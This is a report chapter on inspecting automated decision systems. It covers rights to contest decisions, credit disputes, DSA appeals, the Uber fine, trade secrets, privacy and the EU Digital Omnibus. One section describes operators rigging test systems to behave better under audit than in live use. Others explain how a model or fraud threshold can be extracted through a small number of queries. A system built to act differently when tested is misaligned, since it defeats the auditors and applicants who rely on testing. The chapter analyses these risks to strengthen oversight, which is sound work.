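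People also need a way to act if officials don't. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) separates duties that bind an agency from rights that an affected person can invoke. The title comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who used the Sanskrit words *niti* for formal rules and institutions and *nyaya* for what these deliver in people's lives. The paper assesses any law, register or plan by identifying who is affected, what harm someone is tracking, where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the problem.

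Gaikwad and colleagues applied these questions to North Carolina, where they interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council. They also analysed 49 AI governance documents from 19 states. North Carolina's agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems and "shall provide notice to those who may be impacted". But the document that sets these requirements also says that it creates no rights enforceable against the state. If an agency forgets to tell a benefits claimant about an AI system, it has broken the notice rule, but she can't enforce it.

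She has an ordinary right to appeal a benefits decision and to review her case file. But as Gaikwad and colleagues point out, someone who doesn't know that AI was involved has little reason to raise it.

The study gives a practical explanation for this gap. A governor can order agencies to list their systems, and existing staff can do the work. A right to challenge a decision needs legislation, and a complaints office needs funding and staff. The council can only advise, and one member told the researchers that its plan "has recommendations, the budget has mandates". North Carolina planned a public feedback channel by December 2026 and disclosure of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027. Inventories and published plans may win the public's trust before people have any way to challenge a decision, and so reduce the pressure to create one. The paper presents this as a risk to test and has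 not shown that it is happening.

The answers for the other inspections in this section are also uneven:

| Inspection | Who sees the records behind it | What an affected person can start |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs | Authorities that request them | A complaint to an authority |
| New York's bias audits | The auditor | A complaint to the city |
| Canada's AI register | Each department | Nothing, through the register |

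Colorado's new law gives people a limited right to request a correction or a human review. If a company ignores the request, only the state's attorney general can sue it under that law. This can work well if the attorney general has enough staff and is interested in the case. Inspection by officials is compatible with individual rights, which are most useful where that inspection has failed.

### Inspection by unions and associations

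A union or association can have some of the advantages of both professional inspectors and affected individuals. It can afford an expert, it sees many cases, and it answers to the people affected. Stewart thought such groups might make the best use of a right to test systems.

Suppose 400 drivers who work through an app each request their own records and give them to their union. Half work mostly at night. The company has suspended 45 of the 200 night drivers for low "reliability" and 15 of the 200 day drivers. Night drivers were three times as likely to be suspended, which no driver could have seen from his own file. Perhaps the app counts a delay as the driver's fault even when a restaurant has closed early. The union can now ask about that, and each suspended driver has a specific reason to seek a review.

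These figures come from union members, who may not be typical drivers. If suspended night drivers were especially likely to join the union, the gap would look larger than it is. The company has every driver's records and could check, so the union's figures are best used to demand an answer from the company.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to give drivers more information about automated decisions. A drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported the cases. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to bring a data protection complaint for them.

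The AI Act adds little, since Article 26 requires an employer to inform workers' representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, but not to give them the logs. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work goes further for people who find work through apps. It requires companies to explain their automated monitoring and decision systems to workers' representatives, who may bring in an expert of their choice. A company with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

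Most other affected people have no such organisation. Rejected job applicants don't know one another, and refused borrowers are unlikely to have an association of their own. Consumer groups and tenants' unions could collect records in the same way, but they would first have to find the people affected. An association also won't take up every case. If an app's rule gives most drivers more work but wrongly suspends a few, the union may prefer not to challenge it.

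## Whether inspection changes what happens to people

Someone who inspects a system's records may find an error. The operator may then reverse its decision, and may also change how it treats everyone else. Each of these can happen without the next. The refused loan applicant could find the old car loan in her file and still not get the new loan, or she could get it while the lender keeps using out-of-date files for other people. Under Robodebt, tribunals cancelled individual debts for years while the government kept averaging incomes. Stewart's study of 168 cases counted court orders, regulators' findings and settlements all as successes, so it provides little information about which of these results people got.

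Most of the other evidence comes from counts of disputes and appeals, which cover only people who complained. Those people are more likely than others to have grounds for complaint.

### Disputes over credit files

Since 1971, US law has let people learn what information a credit bureau holds on them and dispute it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. It usually passes the dispute to the lender that supplied the entry, and the lender checks its own records and replies.

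In December 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, reported to Congress on what happened when 1,001 people checked their files at the three national bureaus. A researcher went through the files with each person and helped them look for mistakes that could affect their credit score. Out of every 1,000 participants, roughly:

- 260 found at least one possible mistake of this kind;
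- 205 got a bureau to change a file;
- 130 saw their score change as a result;
- 50 moved into a better risk category, which might get them a cheaper loan.

About four in five of the people who filed a dispute got some change to their credit report, which is good evidence that people can spot errors in their own data. It is weaker evidence that they could do so alone, because a researcher helped each participant. A change also doesn't prove that the entry was wrong, since a bureau has to delete any entry that the lender fails to confirm in time.

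In 2015 the FTC reported on 121 participants with at least one dispute that the credit bureaus had not settled in their favour. Of these, 37 came to accept that their file was right. The other 84 still thought it was wrong, and half of those planned to drop the dispute.

More recent figures are harder to interpret. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that takes complaints about financial companies, received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, roughly 85% of them about credit or other consumer reports. These totals don't show how many files were wrong, because one person can complain several times and credit repair firms send complaints in bulk.

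The rate of corrections depends heavily on how the bureaus treat complaints. In January 2022 the agency reported that the three bureaus had given relief, such as a correction, in fewer than 2% of the complaints it examined from 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureaus had stopped fully answering the many complaints they suspected outside firms were behind. Credit files can't have become that much more accurate in two years. A year later the agency reported that the rate of relief had risen again, though people's right to see and dispute their files had stayed the same throughout.

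Government officials secured some changes in the credit bureaus' practices. In a 2015 agreement with New York's attorney general, the three bureaus promised that if a lender stood by a disputed entry, trained staff would review the documents the person had sent in. They also agreed to wait 180 days before listing a medical debt, to give insurers time to pay.

None of these figures measures how many decisions were reversed. If a bureau deletes the finished car loan from the applicant's file, the lender's refusal still stands and she has to apply again. The FTC did not follow participants to see whether they got better loans.

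### Appeals against social media platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must give the facts behind its decision, identify the rule or law it applied, disclose whether it used automated tools, and explain how to appeal. The user can appeal to the platform itself, to an independent body certified under Article 21, or to a court.

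The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems by February 2026. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, which is more cases than any court could hear.

This doesn't mean that platforms get 30% of their billions of yearly decisions wrong, since people presumably appeal against the ones that look mistaken. It is also unclear how much the statements of reasons contributed. Someone who posted a photograph of her garden knows what was in it, and could have appealed knowing only that it had been removed. The statement helps more when it reveals something she didn't know, such as which rule the platform thinks she broke.

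The independent bodies handle far fewer cases. They reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The number has since grown quickly. The Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe alone made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026.

The centre asks the platform for the post in dispute and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, without judging whether the platform was right. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results for the year:

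| What the user challenged | Decided by default | Decided after seeing the post | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of their own post | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A harmful post left up | About 1,100 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of their account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Altogether the centre overturned 1,714 decisions after seeing the post, upheld 1,193, and made 7,378 default decisions in users' favour because the platform had sent no material. Users therefore won 88% of the time, but four in five of those wins were defaults. The 59% of reviewed decisions that the centre overturned is a better guide to how often platforms were wrong in the cases that reached it. Even that figure may mislead, because platforms might find some kinds of post easier to send than others.

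The centre has since reported that it received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. More than 1,000 of its cases concerned posts that people had reported as possible scams and the platforms had left up. According to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), the centre found that the post broke the platform's rules in 86% of these cases. The person affected in a scam case is often someone other than the poster, such as someone who might lose savings to a false investment offer.

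### When the platform sends nothing

Suspended users have the most trouble getting a real review. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre had more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta, which owns both platforms, supplied the relevant post in fewer than 100 of those disputes.

The centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes say they can't find it, even though the user has supplied the details the platforms agreed would be enough. Sometimes they send the short description from the user's profile instead, which is of little use. YouTube at first sent no posts, and its spokesperson said the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube later agreed with the centre on how to share data and has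 begun sending material.

Default decisions test in practice an idea from Stewart's proposal, that a reviewer should presume in a person's favour if the operator has not kept the model version that assessed her. The presumption is meant to give operators a reason to keep and produce their records. It has not had that effect here, because decisions by Article 21 bodies do not bind the platforms. A platform that sends nothing loses the case but can leave the account closed. The user gets a decision in her favour without a finding on whether she broke a rule, and she may not get her account back. The centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

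A presumption would work better if the reviewer could order the operator to reopen the account. But it would then sometimes put other users at risk by restoring accounts that had been used for fraud or harassment, just because nobody at the platform had found the file.

### Whether the platforms carry out the decisions

Appeals Centre Europe still gets no consistent information on whether platforms follow its decisions, but it knows that some have. A Czech photographer blurred an artistic nude in line with Meta's rules, but Facebook removed it, and the photographer challenged the removal in December 2025. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta put it back in March 2026.

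User Rights, a Berlin-based dispute settlement body, asks platforms what they did. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that User Rights found 84.4% of the platform decisions in its concluded cases unjustified. Many of these findings were defaults, made because information was missing. Among disputes over restricted posts where the platform should have supplied the post, User Rights decided 66% on this basis, almost always for the user. When it carried out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time.

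The platforms differ enormously in what they do next. Almost 90% of User Rights' cases about TikTok ended with the platform treating the post as User Rights had recommended, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. These percentages include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so there was nothing for the platform to do. The share of users who got what they asked for is more telling:

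- 69% at TikTok;
- 53% at LinkedIn;
- below 7% at Meta's platforms.

Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice to platforms, so both groups have an interest in the system's success. The poor figures for Meta don't help promote the system, but they fit the article's argument that platforms should cooperate more.

More encouragingly, the same data shows that platforms reversed their decisions in 35.8% of completed cases after User Rights passed on the user's explanation and before anyone ruled. The share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. So some operators will correct a decision once an outsider asks about it, even though the outsider can't force them to. It isn't clear from the figures whether the user's explanation persuaded them or they wanted to avoid the trouble of a dispute.

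Changes in a platform's general practice are harder to find. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, have sent Appeals Centre Europe large numbers of posts that platforms had left up, both to get them taken down and to collect enough examples to prove a pattern. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of the more than 1,000 cases it reviewed for them. In the Slovak cases, most of the posts had got past the platforms' automated filters or had never been assessed. The centre knows of only a handful of these posts that a platform then removed. It has passed examples to the European Commission for a report on wider risks.

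Eder and colleagues argue that platforms could use dispute bodies' decisions to adjust their filters and retrain staff, and would then pay for fewer disputes. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, are less optimistic about the financial incentives. The platform currently pays the fee whichever side wins, so a platform with a good defence saves nothing on that case by producing the evidence for it. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rule also rewards dispute bodies for handling many cases instead of deciding them well, and they want empirical research on the problem soon.

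### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

In 2020, Uber and Ola drivers took the companies to court in Amsterdam because they thought the companies had not fully answered their requests for data. Some had lost their Uber accounts after the company suspected them of fraud.

Uber said its employees had made those decisions, and in March 2021 the district court largely accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the employees' part had been little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what they knew or were qualified to judge. The court ordered Uber to explain to the drivers how it had made the decisions, and how its software set fares and matched drivers with passengers. Ola had to explain, among other things, the fraud scores and profiles it kept on its drivers.

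The order required Uber to give the drivers information but did not reopen their accounts. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two drivers enough information and ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties.

The rulings are good evidence that a right of access can expose a company's practices. A driver's file would not normally show whether the employee who confirmed a suspension had thought about it. A judge considered that question because the drivers had asked for their data, received less than they wanted and could sue for the rest. But the drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group, which most people who ask a company for their file lack.

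### The French complaint and the fine on Uber

In 2020 more than 170 French Uber drivers complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. Because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, the Dutch authority took over the case, and it has now fined Uber three times as a result. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the first two fines as €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024, for sending their data outside the EU.

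The third fine, in August 2026, was €824,990,000. The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had blocked drivers without human involvement. The software suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

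Uber calls the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent removal. It also says few people were affected, citing the 126 drivers it removed in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of the period and leaves out everyone suspended over suspected fraud, the subject of the French drivers' first complaints.

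Uber's answer on permanent removals is a little unclear. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports that Uber says it "no longer" removes drivers permanently by automated systems alone, which suggests that it may once have done so.

The size of the fine reflects the size of the company more than the number of drivers. EU law caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that this one is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion. Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision by October 2026, when the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, published its summary of the case. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, as the summary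 is titled, also says that Uber has stopped the violations.

The case began with the drivers, who knew that their accounts had been closed, what Uber had told them about it and what they had really been doing that day. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped them ask for data about the decisions, and Sterling reports that this eventually led to the Dutch investigation. The Ligue then combined 171 drivers' experiences into one complaint. One suspended driver might have been unlucky or dishonest, but 171 gave the authorities a reason to look for a fault in the system.

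Only the regulator had the powers to establish the central finding, that no human had taken part. This required examining Uber's internal workings, which a driver could not do with a copy of his own file. CNIL says it worked with the Dutch authority on the checks and on analysing the evidence they obtained. Only a regulator could impose the fine. The case therefore supports both sides of the argument about who should inspect, because officials proved the violation but began looking after affected people's questions prompted them to.

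It is less clear what made Uber change. The violations ended in 2022 and the fine came in 2026, so the fine cannot have ended them. The complaint, the investigation or the Amsterdam lawsuit may have, or Uber may have had its own reasons.

The fine does not repay the drivers either. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. A driver whose account Uber wrongly closed in 2018 has waited eight years. Even if the appeal fails, he will have to win another case to recover his lost income.

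### Explanations that make people less likely to appeal

Inspection may also affect whether people challenge a decision. In the study described earlier, researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

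ResponseSource reports average answers on a scale from one to seven. Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it reached the recommendation. Both figures are above the midpoint of 4, so the average participant was still inclined to appeal, but less strongly.

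If inspecting a system leads someone not to appeal its decision, that could be good for them if they would have lost, since an appeal costs money and can mean months of worry. It could also be bad, because some of the people who decide not to appeal would have won.

Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly. Without an explanation, half of those who wrongly lost appeal, and so do half of those who rightly lost. One court then gives an explanation that reassures everyone equally, while another gives one that includes the facts the AI used, so that people can check them.

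| | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 right rulings | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Reassuring explanation | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Explanation with the facts used | 80 | 270 | 350 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals. With the first, ten more people live with a wrong ruling. With the second, thirty more people challenge a wrong ruling, and 180 fewer people file a hopeless appeal. These figures are invented, and the Dublin experiment can't show which row is closer to the truth, because its rulings were imaginary and so neither right nor wrong. It also measured what people said they would do, and someone who has actually lost a home or custody of a child may react differently.

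It found that the feeling of being respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This is a reason for caution, because a court can be respectful and still get the ruling wrong. An experiment could plant a factual error in some of the rulings and show participants the facts, to test whether explanations help them tell good grounds for appeal from bad ones.

People's ratings of fairness can't replace a test of whether inspection changes what happens to them. In an online experiment by the psychologist Pfeuffer, 929 people judged AI systems that allocated resources and varied in transparency. Whether the outcome was favourable predicted their sense of fairness and trust better than any other single factor. Their ratings may therefore reflect whether they got what they wanted rather than whether the process was sound.

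Courts may not notice the difference either. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, describes a review that found the justice system measures AI by efficiency gains rather than by whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. By that measure, the reassuring explanation in the table would count as an improvement, because it saves the court 100 appeals.

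## Trade secrets, other people's data, gaming and the cost of requests

A lender that opens its records to refused applicants could give away secrets to competitors, expose other customers' finances and teach dishonest people how to get a loan. It would also have to pay for answering the requests. Each worry is reasonable, but applies much more to some kinds of inspection than to others.

### Trade secrets

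A lender may have lost money on bad loans while learning which applicants repay. A competitor that obtained its model would gain that knowledge without the losses. If the lender rents the model, the provider could also lose a product it sells to many other banks.

How much a competitor could learn depends on what the applicant sees:

| What the refused applicant sees | What a competitor could learn from it |
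|---|---|
| Her application and credit file | Which data the lender buys |
| Figures calculated from them, such as the 45% debt ratio | Some of the measures the model uses |
| Her score and the cut-off | How much risk the lender accepts |
| Scores for altered versions of her application | How much each item counts |
| The trained model | Everything needed to run a copy |

She needs only the first row to find the finished car loan, and the lender can hardly claim her own debts as a trade secret. The cut-off reveals more about the lender's business, but the lender can change it at any time, so a competitor's knowledge of it would soon be out of date.

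Test results are harder to judge. Stewart argues that testing shows how a system behaves without disclosing what is inside it. That is truer of complicated models than of simple ones. The lender's formula in the earlier example uses only debt ratio, credit history and income. Someone who gets scores for the original application and for three copies, each with one item changed, can calculate all three weights. For instance, cutting the debt ratio by ten points raises the score from 0.73 to 0.79, so each point of debt ratio lowers the score by 0.006.

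A formula of this kind with *n* items takes *n* + 1 queries to copy, so Stewart's limit of 50 would protect only formulas with at least 50 items. Pasquale's imaginary lender, which scores people on 500 items, would be safe from one applicant but not from eleven who pooled their queries. Models in which the items affect one another take far more queries to copy, and Stewart makes the similar point that systems with many inputs are harder to extract. But credit scoring often relies on fairly simple formulas, so some lenders have reason to worry that theirs could be copied.

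Companies tend to guard their code most closely, but people rarely need it to check a decision. *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms* (Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, 2023) distinguishes the program that trains a model from the trained model and the code that runs it. The training program does not show how the model will behave, because that also depends on the data, the settings and sometimes the order in which the program reads the data. An inspector can usually learn more by testing the model on invented cases.

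If an inspector does need the code, Hauer and colleagues suggest that the company could upload each major version to a server that only a lawyer can open, or let the inspector read it at the company's offices. In the EU, a company that pleads trade secrecy must already show the disputed information to an authority or a court. These arrangements keep the secret from the applicant too, so she must trust whoever reads the code for her.

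Another EU law, the Data Act, gives people access to data from connected products such as cars. A courier who leases a van could use the law to get the van's record of her driving and check an app's rating of her. According to the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, a company can withhold specific data as a trade secret in exceptional cases if it shows that disclosure would cause it serious economic damage. The governments disagree about how easily companies should be able to claim trade secrecy.

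The European Commission wants to add a second ground for refusal, a high risk that the secret will reach organisations in countries that protect trade secrets less well. In comments to the Council of the EU in June 2026, Czechia objected that the text then under discussion would make the exemptions "widely applicable".

### Other people's data

A loan applicant can test altered versions of her own application without seeing anyone else's data. But if she wants to know whether the lender treated her the same as other applicants, she has to learn something about them. Suppose she asks to see ten approved applications with the same debt ratio as hers. Even without names, she would recognise one from a 61-year-old vet in her village.

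An agent's log can reveal more about other people. The agent that mishandled the leaking ceiling also dealt with the landlord's other tenants, so its full log might include one tenant's rent arrears and another's hospital appointment.

Redaction (blanking out identifying details) works if the rest still makes sense. Suppose the plumber had replied, "Finished at Mrs Kelly's, coming to you at two." With the name blanked out, the tenant could still see that the plumber had finished a different job and that the agent had misread the message. But somebody has to go through the log line by line, and an employee of the operator might also blank out parts that embarrass the operator. A reviewer with the full log could check for this.

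Aggregation means giving totals instead of individual cases. The lender could tell the applicant that it approved 62 of the 80 people with a debt ratio between 40% and 50%. This can still reveal one person's result if she compares two totals. If the figure was 61 of 79 the day before, and she knows that only her neighbour has had a decision since, she can tell that he got his loan.

The lender can prevent this by updating the figures rarely, rounding them and not reporting on small groups. But unfair treatment is easy to miss in small groups. For example, a lender that had refused all four of its blind applicants could truthfully say the group was too small to report.

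Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a record, but it doesn't hide other people's details from whoever has the key. In a public log of encrypted receipts, outsiders can still count the entries and see when they arrived. The encryption also has to stay secure for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the log.

A permanent log may conflict with the GDPR, which gives people the right to have their data erased in some circumstances. If the log's operator removes an entry, the root changes, which looks the same as tampering. One solution is to keep the receipt outside the log and publish only a hash of the receipt combined with a long random number. Once every holder has deleted the receipt and the random number, nobody can work out from the hash what the receipt contained. For encrypted entries, destroying every copy of the key has a similar effect.

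Whether this counts as erasure is less certain. The GDPR covers only data about identifiable people. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on pseudonymised data, in which a code typically replaces the name. The court held that such data is not automatically personal "in all cases and for every person". By that reasoning, a leftover hash might be personal data for a company that can still link it to a customer, but not for a stranger who reads the log. The company would then have to destroy the link as well.

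Deletion can also harm an affected person. If the plumber had his messages erased, the tenant could lose her best evidence. The GDPR lets an organisation keep data that it needs for a legal claim, but this helps only if the organisation knows that a claim is likely. Stewart proposes that operators keep logs for three years so that people can test past decisions. That would help people who discover a problem late, but the logs could be stolen at any time during those three years.

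### When inspection helps people cheat

Fraud checks work partly because fraudsters don't know what triggers them. Suppose an insurer looks more closely at any claim a customer makes within 14 days of buying a policy. A dishonest customer who learns this will wait until day 15, and the check will mostly catch honest people who happened to need to claim early.

This objection is strong when people can fake an input, or change it without changing what it is supposed to measure. Anyone can type a false job title, and waiting two weeks doesn't make a claim any more honest. The objection is much weaker when the input is true and hard to change. If a lender announces that it wants a debt ratio below 33%, some applicants will pay off debts to qualify, and the lender will get the safer borrowers it wanted. Others may lie about their debts, but the lender can check the credit bureau's file.

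Welfare claimants could not have gamed Robodebt's income averaging by learning how it worked, because it used past earnings that the tax office already had on file. Keeping the method secret therefore did little to prevent fraud and made the method's error harder to find.

Many hiring tools fall somewhere in between. An engineer can write "Spring Boot, REST" on her CV whether or not she can use them. But if the right words are enough to pass the screening, the employer already has a problem, because applicants who can pay for advice will know which words to use.

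Stewart gives three replies to the objection that people would game the system. They would test a copy of the system and see only its assessments, the limit of 50 queries would stop them from mapping how it behaves, and fair housing testing has operated in the United States since 1968 despite similar fears.

The query limit does little to protect a simple fraud rule. Suppose a bank holds any transfer above a secret threshold, which is a whole number of euros up to 10,000. A fraudster tests 5,000 and, if that passes, 7,500. Each answer halves the range, so 14 queries are enough to find the exact threshold, because 2¹⁴ (16,384) is more than 10,000. With 50 queries, the fraudster could find three such thresholds. Stewart's right applies only after a decision against someone, but an organised gang could easily sacrifice one account to get access.

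Stewart therefore proposes that licensed representatives test the systems used for fraud detection and national security. A representative could tell a blocked customer whether she had grounds to appeal without revealing what had triggered the check. Stewart would allow only limited testing, or testing through a representative, in content moderation, insurance and education. For recommendations and advertising, people would get only aggregate information.

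A representative still needs the customer's help. If the bank blocked her because of five payments from a stranger, only she may know that he was buying her old furniture. She has to hear about the payments to explain them, even if she never learns how many trigger a block. Operators should not be able to avoid inspection just by mentioning fraud, since Uber also cited fraud as the reason for some of its automated suspensions.

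### Operators that behave better under test

Operators can cheat too. Stewart warns that a company could make its system ignore the changes people usually test while still discriminating against real applicants. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud, in which carmakers programmed engines to run more cleanly during official tests.

Suppose Maria Gonzalez's employer did this. She submits her original application to the test system and gets 0.42, the same score as before, which reassures her. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and gets 0.43. She concludes that her age made no difference, but the live system would have scored the changed application 0.71. Nothing in her own results would reveal the trick, and she would be worse off than if she had no test, because the employer could now use the results against her.

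Stewart suggests three defences. Regulators could run unannounced tests with unusual changes, operators would have to log any difference between how they process test queries and real ones, and operators that treated the two differently would face penalties. The unannounced tests are probably the most useful, if the operator cannot tell them from real applications. Disguising a test is fairly easy with a CV, but for a loan, a regulator would need a credit bureau to create a convincing file for somebody who doesn't exist. The logging rule is weaker, because a company willing to rig the test would probably falsify the log too.

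The commitments Kroll and colleagues proposed would make cheating harder, because the employer would have to prove that the rejection and the test results came from the same model.

### What inspection costs

Hauer and colleagues give one of the few published sets of cost estimates. They go through the stages of building a system and estimate what it would cost to disclose information about each. Some of the results are:

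| What the company discloses | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| The uses it designed the system for | No considerable cost |
| Which data items it chose, and why | Very low |
| How it dealt with missing or wrong data | Comparatively low |
| The system's full requirements | From almost nothing to considerable |
| How it collected the training data | Low for new data, possibly very high for old data |

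A company that records its choices as it works can publish them with little extra effort. Old data is harder to document because people may have forgotten how it was collected. Hauer and colleagues note that documenting a dataset afterwards is often impossible, so a strict documentation rule could make the dataset unusable. Requirements documents can contain trade secrets or details that would help someone manipulate the system, so a company might have to pay staff to select what it can safely publish.

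Hauer and colleagues also count public reaction as a cost. The operator of an Austrian system that predicted unemployed people's job prospects had to defend it in several public discussions after activists and scientists called it discriminatory. This took work, but such discussion is part of what disclosure is supposed to achieve, so it is odd to count it only as a cost.

These estimates are rough judgements, and Hauer and colleagues say that real costs have to be worked out for each sector or even each system. The estimates also cover information that a company mostly publishes once, whereas requests from individuals keep coming and their cost depends on how many people ask.

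Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people a year, 2% of them ask for their records, and each request takes an hour of staff time at €40. The lender pays €80,000 a year, or 80 cents for each refusal. If a campaign persuades 30% of those refused to ask, the bill rises to €1.2 million. Software that lets people download their own records would cut the cost of each request, but a small firm might not be able to afford to build it. Redacting other people's details from an agent's log could take far longer than an hour.

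### The EU's plan to limit access requests

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The AI part became law in July 2026 and delayed the AI Act's logging duties. The rest, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation. Rijo reports that the Commission estimates its changes would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though that figure covers much more than access requests.

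The GDPR already lets an organisation charge for a request or refuse it if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission would extend this to people who use the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, has narrower wording. The main differences are:

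| | GDPR now | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a request is abusive | No separate rule | The person uses it for purposes other than data protection | The operator can demonstrate an abusive intention |
| Very broad requests | No separate rule | Count as excessive | No separate rule |
| Proof that a request is excessive | The operator must demonstrate it | A lower standard of proof | The Commission's lower standard removed |
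| Fully automated decisions | A right not to be subject to them, with exceptions | Allowed under listed conditions | A right not to be subject to them, with exceptions |
| Contracts, if a human could also decide | This can count against automation | This does not rule out automation | This does not rule out automation |

The fourth row matters because EU regulators read the current wording as a ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs in March that the Council was dropping the Commission's restructuring of that article (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

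The case for relief rests on people who use access requests to extract money. In the examples both texts give, someone sends a request mainly to claim compensation over how the company handles it, or offers to withdraw a request in return for a payment. A small company without a lawyer might well pay. Using requests this way has nothing to do with checking a decision, and a rule against it seems fair.

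Many companies want wider relief. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is retreating from simplifying GDPR rules. But Berjon (2026), in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, finds that only a few provisions in the original package simplify the rules, and that more of them would work against the Commission's own aims.

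The Commission's wording is a problem because people who want to contest a decision often have a purpose other than data protection, such as getting a job back or getting a loan. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a dental patient could get a free first copy of the records to prepare a claim against the dentist. Under the Commission's text, the dentist could argue that such a request was an abuse.

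*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study of how the changes might affect workers by the European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to Europe's trade unions. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four past cases, including those against Uber and Ola, and concluded that the companies would have had more grounds to refuse the drivers' requests. Drivers might have had to make their requests more specific, challenge refusals or find a lawyer just to get their data.

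The study also says Uber could have argued that automated checks were necessary for its contracts with the drivers it suspended for suspected fraud, even though a human could have made the decisions. It does not show that a court would have agreed. Its point about access is stronger, because the investigation that led to Uber's €825 million fine began when drivers asked for their data. A refusal at that stage might have stopped the case before any authority heard of it.

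The Council's June wording would probably protect those drivers better, because Uber would have had to show an abusive intention. But the draft's examples of abuse include a request made only to get compensation for an alleged breach, or one meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company facing a lawsuit might say that almost any request for evidence is meant to do the latter. A narrower rule against offering to withdraw a request in exchange for money would address the clearest abuse without affecting those drivers.

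Governments did not adopt the June draft, which came off the Council's agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, according to *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026). Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the measures would reduce compliance costs. Governments may have changed the wording on access requests after June, but most coverage of the October position concerns AI training and cookies.

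The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) criticises a different part of the October text, arguing that it would almost automatically make it lawful for companies to use personal data "in the context of AI" without consent. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". In Rudl's more cautious description, the rule lets companies train AI on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest", and people keep a right to object.

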